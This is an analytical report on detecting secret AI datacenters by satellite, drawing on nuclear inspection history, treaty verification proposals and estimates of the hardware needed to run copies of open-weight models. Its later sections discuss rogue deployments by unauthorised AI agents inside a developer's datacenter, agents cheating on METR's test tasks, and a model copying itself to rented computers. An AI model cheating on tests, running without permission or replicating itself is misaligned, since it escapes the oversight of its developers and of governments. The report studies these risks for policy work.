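The October 2024 announcement was accurate, but the claim about the steel was not, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. The April 3 picture is weaker evidence than the pictures from May and June because it was taken 18 days before the press release. The later pictures show that builders were still laying the floor weeks after the frame was supposedly finished. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

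Khazna first promised to begin operating less than a year after the announcement. The revised date is 26 months after the announcement, well within the industry's usual range. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a building starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished. The roof was still under construction on November 13, 2025, so the rule gives a start no earlier than mid-April 2026. An analyst could have used free images to rule out the original date, but not to determine the actual one.

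The May 2024 picture also shows a problem with measuring the detection window from the start of groundwork. Two construction yards were visible beside a housing development and a power station, but nothing in the picture suggested a datacenter, and the announcement came five months later.

### Late projects in the United States

Many American projects were running late in 2026, though analysts disagree about how many. On April 16 the Financial Times reported that almost 40 percent of US datacenter projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The figure came from SynMax, which sells satellite analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes one case, a 1.4-gigawatt campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Shackelford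 County, Texas. Delivery was due in the second half of 2026, but in early April builders had cleared land for six of the ten buildings, and only one plot showed signs of development. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle said their projects were on schedule.

In February the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to 11 gigawatts of data center capacity due in 2026 had no signs of construction. In July *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that another firm, Currence, had found no visible construction for about 11 of the 16 gigawatts due that year. The two figures are so close that they may come from the same data.

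Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, object that such counts take developers' press releases at face value. Many of the late projects had no customer, financing or equipment on order, so they were never going to open in 2026. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had changed its year-end forecast for the big cloud companies' own datacenters by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast and so has a reason to defend it, but the explanation is convincing. Delays to projects that exist only as press releases don't matter to a search for working datacenters.

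Analysts have found delays at some datacenter sites. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling took longer than putting up the building. Satellite images show enough chillers for 25 megawatts going onto the roof in September 2025. On December 15 workers were still installing the second batch, and the full 50 megawatts took ten or eleven months. At an Oracle site in New Mexico, SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029 instead of 2027, after trouble with permits and a gas pipeline.

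Delays lengthen the detection window, but a secret project might avoid some of them. A government that wanted a hidden datacenter could ignore its own permit rules and override local opposition. It would still need electricians, pipe fitters, transformers and chillers, and shortages of these have slowed even companies rushing to build.

### What shortens the window

Reusing a building removes the clearest early sign, cleared land. The first visible change is then new equipment outside, which appears late in the work. Iran probably reused existing tunnels at Fordow, and xAI reused a building in Memphis. Meta's Prometheus datacenter in Ohio opened as a conventional one in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025. According to GlobeSt, Epoch AI expected its power to rise from 319 to more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026. Epoch's early December figure of 676 megawatts of IT power implies roughly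 950 for the whole facility, using the factor of 1.4 given earlier, so the expansion seems to have been slower than planned.

Temporary structures also save time. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* describes five tents, each of about 125,000 square feet (11,600 square meters), that Meta put up outside its datacenter in New Albany, Ohio. Work began between April and June 2026, according to city permits, and satellite images show that all five are standing. The first five permanent buildings there took two to three years. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates that Meta has cut its building time in half. The tents are still as conspicuous from above as a warehouse, and the chips inside still need cooling.

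Generating power on site lets an owner skip the wait for a grid connection. Cleanview counts about 2 gigawatts of such capacity already running at American datacenters and thinks it could reach 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. But power plants can take longer to build than the halls they serve. Two 200-megawatt gas plants for Meta's tents had been under construction for about a year and were still not quite finished. An analyst watching the plants would have had more warning than one watching the tents. Turbines are also scarce, and Tom's Hardware reports that some ordered in 2025 will not arrive until between 2028 and 2030.

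The window can disappear if the building is already finished. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages that satellites can follow, from site clearing through foundations, steel, roof and outer walls to cooling equipment. Fitting out the inside leaves few traces. Nuclear analysts ran into the same limit at Iran's Arak reactor. By February 2009 the dome was complete, and IAEA officials considered satellite images useless for following further work inside, according to Defense Update's *Iran Nearly Completes Construction of Nuclear Reactor in Arak*. If a datacenter has spare power and cooling, its owner can add chips without changing anything outdoors.

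Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that developers once rented the modest amount of computing they needed, but that scaling up further requires new datacenters. The largest models therefore depend on construction that outsiders can watch. A smaller project can move into existing buildings, which leaves no construction period in which to detect it.

### From first operation to a result

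A site can still be detected in time after it opens if it takes long enough to produce something. For an enrichment plant, that time depends mainly on its capacity and the material fed into it. Scientists told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that Fordow's planned 3,000 centrifuges could have enriched enough uranium for about one bomb a year. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, estimated that 10,000 SWU a year would be enough for one bomb every four months. At the IAEA's assumed amount per bomb, it would be closer to one every six months.

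Making a bomb's worth of uranium takes much less work if the starting material is already partly enriched. It takes a little over 5,000 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 60 SWU from uranium enriched to 60 percent, if the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235. A plant that needs a year to do it from natural uranium could do it from 60 percent uranium in about four days, plus the time to rearrange its machines. In December 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) described Iran feeding more highly enriched uranium into part of Fordow to make 60 percent material faster. One of the two groups of centrifuges had piping that let Iran quickly change what the group produced.

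Analysts can estimate training time the same way. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips reached half their peak speed, the run took about 58 days.

| Site | Result | Production time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 centrifuges, natural uranium | One bomb's worth | About a year |
| Same plant, 60 percent uranium | One bomb's worth | Days, in theory |
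| Reactor like Yongbyon's older one | Plutonium for one bomb | About a year, then reprocessing |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | A model like Grok 4 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2, early December 2026 | A model like Grok 4 | About 4 days |

The last row assumes a single run that uses the entire site, and it excludes the experiments before the run and the testing after it. Companies usually use extra capacity to train larger models instead, so the biggest runs have not become this short, and Epoch AI thinks they could get longer. But a fixed amount of training takes less time with each larger datacenter that someone builds. A stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent similarly shortens the time needed to reach weapons grade, because most of the enrichment work is already done.

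### How often satellites pass

Analysts are now seldom limited by the number of available images. In 2002, analysts looking for Natanz had to find it on Persian maps in the Library of Congress, fax an order form and wait weeks for a CD, according to Deccan Herald's *Iran is moving key facility at nuclear site underground, satellite images show*. Albright and Hinderstein had one image from September 2002 and another from February 2003. Between those dates, Iran almost finished roofing the smallest of the three underground buildings.

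Today Planet's daily pictures have pixels of about 4 meters, and its sharper satellites can photograph a chosen place several times a day at better than one meter, according to ESA's *PlanetScope and SkySat*. European Space Imaging's *Daily Revisits* advertises up to 15 sharp pictures of one place in a day. These figures are the most a customer could order. Epoch AI, which relies on the images available to it, finds that low-resolution images arrive about every three days and high-resolution ones only sporadically, and that bad weather can hide a site in either.

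Over the 122 days of work at Colossus, the free Sentinel-2 satellites would have passed about 24 times and Planet's about 120. Even if cloud spoiled half the pictures, an analyst who already suspected the factory could have followed the work week by week. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* describes weekly checks of more than 680 known American sites by satellite and by drones with thermal cameras. If nobody suspects a site, its pictures go into an archive unexamined. A chiller the size of a shipping container covers about two pixels in Planet's daily pictures, so software scanning them for converted factories would have little detail to use.

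Archived images help more when builders start in the open. Daily pictures of Al Kibar from 2001 onward would probably have included the months before Syria covered the reactor's outline. Analysts could have gone back to them in 2005 and would have identified the reactor sooner, which could have made the window about two years instead of a few months. An owner who knows about the archives can hide the early work by putting up the outer walls first.

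Thermal images could help show when a site starts running, and on March 30, 2026, SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal imaging satellite that replaces one that failed. But frequent passes add little once a datacenter is operating. During a four-day training run at Colossus 2, Sentinel-2 would pass over at most once, and Planet's daily images would show the same roofs and chillers as the week before.

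## From a suspicious site to an inspection

A satellite image rarely proves what a suspicious site is for. The owner can offer an innocent explanation, and other governments may accept it. Someone usually has to go inside to find out, so in nuclear cases satellite images have mostly served as grounds for requesting an inspection, and some governments have refused.

### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. The treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material under a safeguards agreement. North Korea's agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May, North Korea declared a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and said it had extracted a small amount of plutonium there once, in 1990.

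The IAEA had just improved its laboratory methods during its work in Iraq, and North Korea let inspectors take samples without knowing how much the samples could reveal, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, the US government laboratory PNNL's transcript of conversations with former IAEA officials. The isotopes in the waste did not match those in the plutonium. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, compared them to two mismatched gloves in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA 1993). North Korea had to have other plutonium that matched the waste and other waste that matched the plutonium, and it had probably reprocessed fuel several times. The samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

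The inspectors now had a reason to look for waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix said that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. At that rate, the 6 kilograms that Yongbyon's older reactor can make in a year would leave about 1,200 cubic meters, or about half an Olympic swimming pool.

In September 1992, North Korea let IAEA officials visit two sites of interest at Yongbyon. The officials became convinced that one was unrelated to nuclear work. The other seemed to be a one-story building holding military equipment, but satellite images taken during its construction later revealed a lower floor, hidden by landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. Images from that fall also showed a third site being buried. Workers had removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. Its layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad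 that the inspectors already knew.

Commercial satellites could not yet take such pictures, so the agency depended on intelligence services for them. Blix first asked for an informal visit. On February 9, 1993, he formally requested a special inspection, which the IAEA had never demanded at an undeclared site. Later that month the agency's board met in closed session and looked at pictures of the waste site taken before and after the landscaping. The board then called on North Korea, without a vote, to grant access.

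North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that it could not ignore relevant pictures. On March 12, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On April 1, the board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

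The pictures gave the inspectors two places to look, but the samples were the stronger evidence. Without the samples, the agency would have had only pictures of a landscaped field and a military store, and officials had already ruled out one of the three places that had drawn suspicion. The board based its finding of a breach on the refusal of access, because nobody could say how much plutonium was missing.

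The IAEA told its members in 1994 that the safeguards agreement had stayed in force, but inspections had stopped in September 1993, and by December Blix had reported that monitoring of the declared sites had deteriorated too. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) describes new activity at the landscaped site thirty years later, and notes that inspecting the two sites could still provide important information about past nuclear work.

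### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, the same day the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran agreed to an immediate inspection, which the agency planned for June 13. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the agency cancelled the visit.

As of November 13, 2026, inspectors had not seen the Iranian enrichment plant or its design plans. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant contained nuclear material. In February, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) said the agency also did not know whether the plant was operating.

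Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in the tunnel complex under a mountain at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reaches the same conclusion. This is plausible, but satellite images can't confirm it because they show only the entrances. The vehicle traffic that the IAEA reported in February is weak evidence. Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent in the same tunnels, so the vehicles could have been moving uranium, equipping a plant or clearing up damage.

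Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the bombing began. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each. The agency aims to detect within one month if a state diverts a single bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium. By November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months.

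In February 2026 the IAEA rejected Iran's claim that normal inspections were impossible, saying that Iran's duty to cooperate did not depend on the removal of threats. North Korea had made a similar argument in 1993, citing an American and South Korean military exercise, and received much the same answer. Iran's argument is stronger, since bombs fell on its nuclear sites on the day inspectors were due. However, the agency also offered to begin by examining the design of the Isfahan plant at another location, such as the offices of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. The danger at Isfahan does not explain why Iran hasn't accepted this offer.

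On June 10, 2026, the IAEA board demanded information and access from Iran. Twenty-one of its 35 members voted in favor, and Russia, China and Niger voted against (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*). In September the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), where Russia and China can veto any action.

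### Inspection rights

The IAEA's powers come from agreements that each state has signed, and they vary a great deal.

Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, inspectors check declared material at declared sites. They can ask for a special inspection elsewhere if they consider the state's information inadequate, but they get access "in agreement with" the state. If the two sides disagree, the board can declare access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay, as it did in 1993. The board cannot force access itself, so its last resort is a report to the Security Council.

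Another rule governs when a state must tell the agency about a new plant. The original version required design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The modified version, Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the government decides to build. Fordow took between 54 and 66 months to build, and the old rule would have given inspectors only six months' notice. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021. According to a June 2026 report by the IAEA, Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that doesn't apply it.

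The Additional Protocol is an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. It grew out of the IAEA's experiences in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. Iran also stopped applying it in 2021. The agency says that without the protocol it can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

Some other treaties go further on paper. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can call for a short-notice "challenge inspection" at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. The test ban treaty would allow an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometers. A circle of that size is about 36 kilometers across, too small to cover both estimated positions of the 2020 events at Lop Nur, which are 60 kilometers apart.

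| Right | Where it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine IAEA inspection | Declared nuclear sites | Doesn't reach undeclared sites |
| Special IAEA inspection | Other places that inspectors need to see | State can refuse and face the Security Council |
| Access under the Additional Protocol | A wider range of sites and other locations | Only in states that apply it |
| Challenge inspection, chemical weapons | Any site in a member state | Nobody has used it |
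| On-site inspection, nuclear tests | Up to 1,000 square kilometers | Treaty isn't in force |
| Inspection of AI datacenters | Nowhere | No treaty exists |

No treaty gives anyone comparable rights over datacenters. A government that spots a suspicious one abroad can ask questions, publish the image or restrict chip sales, but the owner has no international duty to answer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats datacenter inspections as a long-term goal and notes that governments agreed on the IAEA's model inspection agreement only thirteen years after founding the agency.

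### How a suspicion would lead to a visit

Proposals for AI agreements generally combine regular checks of declared datacenters with some way of investigating undeclared ones. Wasil and colleagues separate methods that a government can use by itself, such as satellite images, customs data and informants, from methods that need the other state's permission. Evidence from the first group could lead to a short-notice challenge inspection, modeled on those in the chemical weapons treaty. One example they give of such evidence is a region importing far more AI chips than its declared datacenters could use.

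*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes challenge inspections central to its draft treaty. They would cover undeclared clusters of chips, chips diverted to secret sites, and forbidden research. The draft relies on member governments to watch one another instead of giving the treaty's own staff a large intelligence service, and the United States and China would also run independent checks. Inspectors would therefore often act on pictures and tips from a rival of the state they were visiting, which is what North Korea objected to in 1993. Drafters could avoid that argument by stating in the treaty that such information is admissible.

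Refusing an inspection can be evidence of a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that other states could presume a violation if a government won't cooperate, and could make the refusal itself a breach. The strength of this evidence depends on how often innocent parties also refuse. Suppose one in ten suspicious datacenters breaks the rules, and nine in ten guilty owners refuse inspection. If one in five innocent owners also refuses, to protect trade secrets, only a third of the refusals come from guilty owners. If one in fifty innocent owners refuses, the share rises to 83 percent.

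These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the proposals emphasize inspections that don't expose secrets. An AI datacenter may hold model weights and customers' data, which a visitor could copy. Innocent owners would have good reason to refuse an inspection until inspectors could show that they wouldn't copy any of it.

Governments may also hesitate to request an inspection. The former officials in PNNL's transcript recall that for years the IAEA did not use its right to special inspections, because a request amounted to a public accusation. The same reluctance may explain why nobody has requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, or the threat of one may have been enough to deter cheating. A fixed quota of visits would reduce the stigma. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, so a visit did not imply wrongdoing.

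### What inspectors would check

Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors at a datacenter compare each chip's identification number with the owner's declared inventory, check that the total computing speed is within the limit, and look for signs of tampering. The inspectors would also examine the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. Some of these checks would require chips with new features, but counting chips would not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could immediately begin visiting datacenters, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

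Counting chips also works fairly well when the owner has little warning. B200 chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s fill about 56 racks, which take time to unplug and truck away. Logs are much easier to remove or falsify, and Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs as an obvious way to cheat.

Establishing what the chips have done is harder. The usual proposal is called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of the work that every chip has done, and inspectors check the register, for example by running part of the work again on computers that both sides trust. They then ask whether the time left unexplained would be enough for a forbidden training run:

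unexplained share needed = operations / (number of H100s × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × seconds)

If chips again reach half their peak speed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would use 3.9 percent of the 30-day capacity of a datacenter with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who had verified 95 percent of the datacenter's work could therefore still have missed such a run. A run of 10²⁵ operations would use 39 percent, which would be difficult to hide, and a run of 10²⁷ could not be completed within the 30 days.

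Larger sites require more precise inspections. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁴ operations would be only 0.39 percent of a month's computation. A small forbidden run is therefore hardest to detect in the largest datacenters, even though they are the easiest to find from orbit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that methods based on sampling may struggle to distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

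They propose several technical ways to make the register harder to fake. Chips could log their own activity, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. The devices and sensors could be added to existing chips, but they expect that all three approaches could be circumvented until much more research is done.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips instead of reading logs, an approach that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates as especially promising. They would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, which involves little traffic, but could not efficiently join the others in a large training run. This would work well for a high limit but would not be enough for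 a low one, because 128 H100s working alone would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months.

Datacenter inspectors could also use numbered seals like those the IAEA puts on containers in nuclear inspections to show whether anyone has opened them. Seals on server racks would reveal tampering, but not what the chips had computed.

### Watching buildings or watching people

Researchers disagree about whether monitoring large datacenters would be enough, or whether governments would also have to watch small owners and individual researchers.

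*Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and suggests that the threshold could be set at hundreds of thousands. Only large organizations run datacenters on that scale, and inspectors would have no reason to examine personal laptops. The paper lists this as an advantage because it limits the potential for government overreach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, in a way that protects trade secrets.

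The main objection is that the amount of computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. At the threefold yearly decline mentioned earlier, a model that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need fewer than 16 in about six years:

years = ln(10,000 / 16) / ln 3 ≈ 5.9

At that size, the owner would not have to declare the chips under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Even much larger groups of chips would fit in buildings that satellites can't tell from ordinary offices. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors might still have to monitor fairly small datacenters, because a cheater could split a training run among many sites.

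Governments could try to stop the decline by banning the research behind it. Scher, who helped write that draft treaty, argues that limits on chips would not last without such a ban. But a research ban has to be enforced against people, and his 28 methods include search warrants for properties and computers, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, reviews of papers before publication, and sting operations. He warns that some may prove undesirable on closer study, and suggests safeguards such as having an international judge accepted by the host country approve each warrant.

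*Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids much of this problem by defining a large project relative to what the leading developers are using at the time. As they build bigger datacenters, the threshold rises and the number of sites to inspect stays manageable. But a rising threshold would miss the smaller owners who each year reach any fixed level of ability. The paper concedes that a powerful model may not need to run on a large scale to be dangerous.

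Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem to the same degree. Centrifuges made enrichment plants much smaller, so inspectors needed wider access, but a bomb still takes kilograms of uranium or plutonium, however skilled its designers are. The IAEA can therefore track the material without monitoring most physicists. If AI had a similar minimum, monitoring datacenters could replace most monitoring of people. Nobody has shown that it does, and estimates of falling costs suggest that any minimum is well below the size of today's largest projects.

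Monitoring large datacenters would still hinder some forbidden research, even without surveillance of the researchers, because that research needs the large-scale tests Scher describes. Such monitoring might be enough for several years under an agreement with a high limit.

Some of the measures aimed at people are far less intrusive than others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes placing auditors in leading AI companies in the same way. The companies' staff would lose some privacy at work, but nobody else would be affected. Auditors would not help against a secret government project or academics working with a handful of chips, which are two of the three kinds of violator Scher considers.

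## Facility detection and models that already exist

Finding a datacenter can warn outsiders about a model before it is trained, but it helps much less once the model exists. Training Grok 4 would have taken about 100,000 H100-equivalents running for roughly two months. That many chips draw about 100 megawatts, and analysts can find sites of that size. But the trained model is a file of weights that anyone who has it can run on far fewer chips in another building, so closing the original datacenter doesn't delete the copies.

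### The hardware for one copy

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, notes that the model uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, or 3.7 percent. The next word may need different ones, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. Each parameter takes up about four bits:

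2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A copy would fit on one large hard drive, and someone with a one-gigabit connection could download it in a little over three hours.

Running the model takes more memory than storing it, because the chips also have to hold the text they are processing. According to *Kimi K3*, an article from the chip-rental company Vast.ai, one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips is enough. The eight chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory, which leaves about 0.9 terabytes for the text after loading the model. Vast.ai has a business reason to make this sound easy, but the memory figures support the claim.

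A B300 draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts. With the overhead factor of 1.74 given earlier, the server would need about 20 kilowatts, a tenth of what the thousand-centrifuge plant uses. That is too small for a satellite to detect.

Many capable models need less. GMI Cloud, which also rents out chips, lists Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 among the models that need eight H100s or similar H200s. Some smaller models need a single H100, and others fit on one gaming graphics card. GMI charges $2.00 an hour for an H100 and $2.60 for an H200, so renting eight for Kimi K2.6 costs $16 to $21 an hour, or roughly $12,000 to $15,000 a month.

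The H100-equivalent is a poor measure of these needs. It is based on eight-bit operations, but Epoch AI says that a four-bit format is more likely for inference. It also doesn't account for memory. Eight B300s count as about 20 H100-equivalents. Eight of the older B200s are about as fast but don't have enough memory for Kimi K3, so running it would take sixteen, or about 40 H100-equivalents. Either machine would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so its owner would have to declare it. A single chip running a smaller model would be far below the limit.

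### Thousands of copies

This table compares the totals for different numbers of B300 servers with the cooling equipment that datacenters of each size usually have. It assumes that all the servers are in one place.

| Copies of Kimi K3 | B300 chips | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Cooling visible outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 0.02 | Nothing distinctive |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air conditioning |
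| 50 | 400 | 1,000 | 1 | Air-cooled chillers |
| 500 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers or large chiller plant |
| 5,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 100 | Very large cooling plant |

A thousand copies in one building would need about 20 megawatts, which is above the size at which Clymer's program found every datacenter in its sample. But the copies don't have to be in one building, because copies of a finished model can work on separate tasks without exchanging anything. Splitting a training run among several sites, by contrast, makes it slower or more expensive. Someone could put 20 copies in each of 50 places, each drawing about 400 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large office building.

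A copy can also do more than one thing at a time. The number of AI agents it can support (an agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) depends on how fast it produces text. Each token, a word or part of a word, takes roughly two operations for every active parameter:

tokens per second = share of peak speed reached × 20 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 104 × 10⁹)

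If the server reaches 5 percent of its peak speed, it produces about 9,500 tokens a second, enough for 190 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. Agents also spend much of their time reading, and long documents take up memory, so 100 agents per copy is a more cautious guess. The true number could be several times higher or lower. At 100 agents per copy, a thousand copies could support 100,000 agents.

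### A model inside its developer's datacenter

Some people worry that an AI system might act against its developer's wishes while still running on the developer's own machines. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) discusses whether AIs can already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, meaning groups of AI agents that run there without permission. It covers work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR reported that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests this is because developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. Cheating on a test is far from running secretly on a company's chips, but it gives a developer reason to check for rogue deployments.

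Nobody outside could tell from a satellite image whether a datacenter was running unauthorized copies of an AI model. At Stargate Abilene, 100 such copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 would use about 2 of the site's 824 megawatts of IT power, or a quarter of one percent. Ordinary variation in workload would affect power use far more. The building, the chillers and the number of chips would not change.

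An inspector on site would also have trouble if they could only count the chips. The compute accounting described earlier would work better, but at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors who verified 95 percent of the work would still leave 5,000 of them unexplained, enough for 250 copies. The developer has better information, including the list of running jobs, the accounts that started them and the traffic leaving the building. Detection therefore depends mainly on the company's own monitoring and on whether outsiders can check that the company does it.

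### A model offered to the public

When a company sells access to a model over the internet, the model's existence is public, and outsiders can learn more about its abilities by asking it questions than by photographing the datacenter. They can test whether it will help with an attack and publish what they find. But they usually can't tell which building produced an answer, how many copies are running, or whether the company uses a stronger model internally.

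If the company keeps the weights to itself, it can also withdraw the model or block a customer. Governments would then know whom to ask and wouldn't have to search for anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a rule allowing states to deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks. To check compliance, inspectors would have to identify which model the chips were running. The paper lists satellite images among the less robust methods that could supplement its six main ones.

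Datacenters could keep running under an international ban on training. Scher points out that under the draft treaty, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer do research to improve the most capable models but could, for instance, continue to serve existing ones. The buildings would still use power and give off heat, so an analyst would need evidence from inside them to know that training had stopped, but could still see whether anyone was building new sites.

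### Copied and openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights or somebody steals them, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. A public release has a known date and company, although nobody can count the copies people make afterward. A theft may leave no public sign. The developer might notice more than a terabyte of data leaving its network, but satellite images of the datacenter would look the same before and after.

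The copy can then run on rented machines in an ordinary commercial datacenter that an analyst may have known about for years and would have no reason to suspect. The rental company knows who is paying and how heavily the customer uses the chips, but it may not know which model is running. Scher suggests that governments could use financial records to detect chip rentals. Customers can also pay by the request to use a service that has already loaded the model, without handling the weights or renting a particular chip.

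In 2024, METR considered whether an AI model could copy itself to outside computers, earn money and rent more of them. It found no decisive barrier, but its analysis is now mainly of historical interest because models, prices and hardware have changed so much. A model can now obtain weights close to the best available without stealing them. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the most capable closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months and 8 points on an index that combines many tests. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

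Four months is short compared with the 12 to 18 months it typically takes to build a datacenter. If analysts notice a new site a year before it opens, they can warn governments about the models its owner might train there. By the time it opens, open-weight models will probably have caught up with what the leading closed models could do when the analysts found the site.

A few copies of an open-weight model can be enough to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Firefox's developers publish these fixes before users receive the update that contains them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed only one click by the victim. GMI says that the slightly older GLM-5.1 needs eight H100s or H200s. If GLM 5.3 needs the same, $1,000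 would cover two to two and a half days of rental.

### Limits on the number of agents

Monitoring might still keep the number of running copies small. Each copy needs chips to run. Chips are expensive and only a few companies make them, so anyone who wanted a very large population of agents would need a large share of the supply. On this view, it matters little that the weights are easy to copy, because the copies can't run without hardware that governments can find or count.

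The argument works well for very large numbers of agents. At 100 agents per copy, a million agents would need 10,000 copies, or about 80,000 B300s and 200 megawatts. That is more power than Huawei's AI halls at Horinger use. Epoch AI estimates that a datacenter costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips, or about $7.6 billion for this one. A government could hide part of such a project, but a criminal group or a runaway AI system would struggle to pay for it. Renting is cheaper at first, but even at GMI's prices for the smaller Kimi K2.6, 10,000 copies would cost at least $117 million a month.

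The rules proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would cover a population of this size, because they apply to thousands of chips or more and are meant to include mass deployment as well as training. They would cover a thousand copies of Kimi K3 on 8,000 chips but not a hundred copies on 800 chips, even though a hundred copies could support 10,000 agents by the rough estimate above. If governments set the threshold at 100,000 chips, only deployments of at least 12,500 copies would be covered.

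The chips also don't have to be in a new or secret building. If 100 customers each rented enough machines for 100 copies, each would use about 800 chips, and no site would need to expand. Rental companies would have to work together to notice that the customers belonged to the same project. Scher lists restricting chips to approved models as a possible method, but he proposes this for chips that their owners have declared. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million chips have no traceable owner. If a tenth of those were as capable as B300s, they could run 12,500 copies.

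The power needed to run models is also falling, because smaller models keep matching the abilities of older, larger ones. It may not fall as fast as the power needed to train them. If it did fall at the nearly fivefold yearly rate described earlier for training, a million agents of today's ability would need about 42 megawatts after one year and 9 after two, down from 200. Satellites aren't known to work well for detecting datacenters that small.

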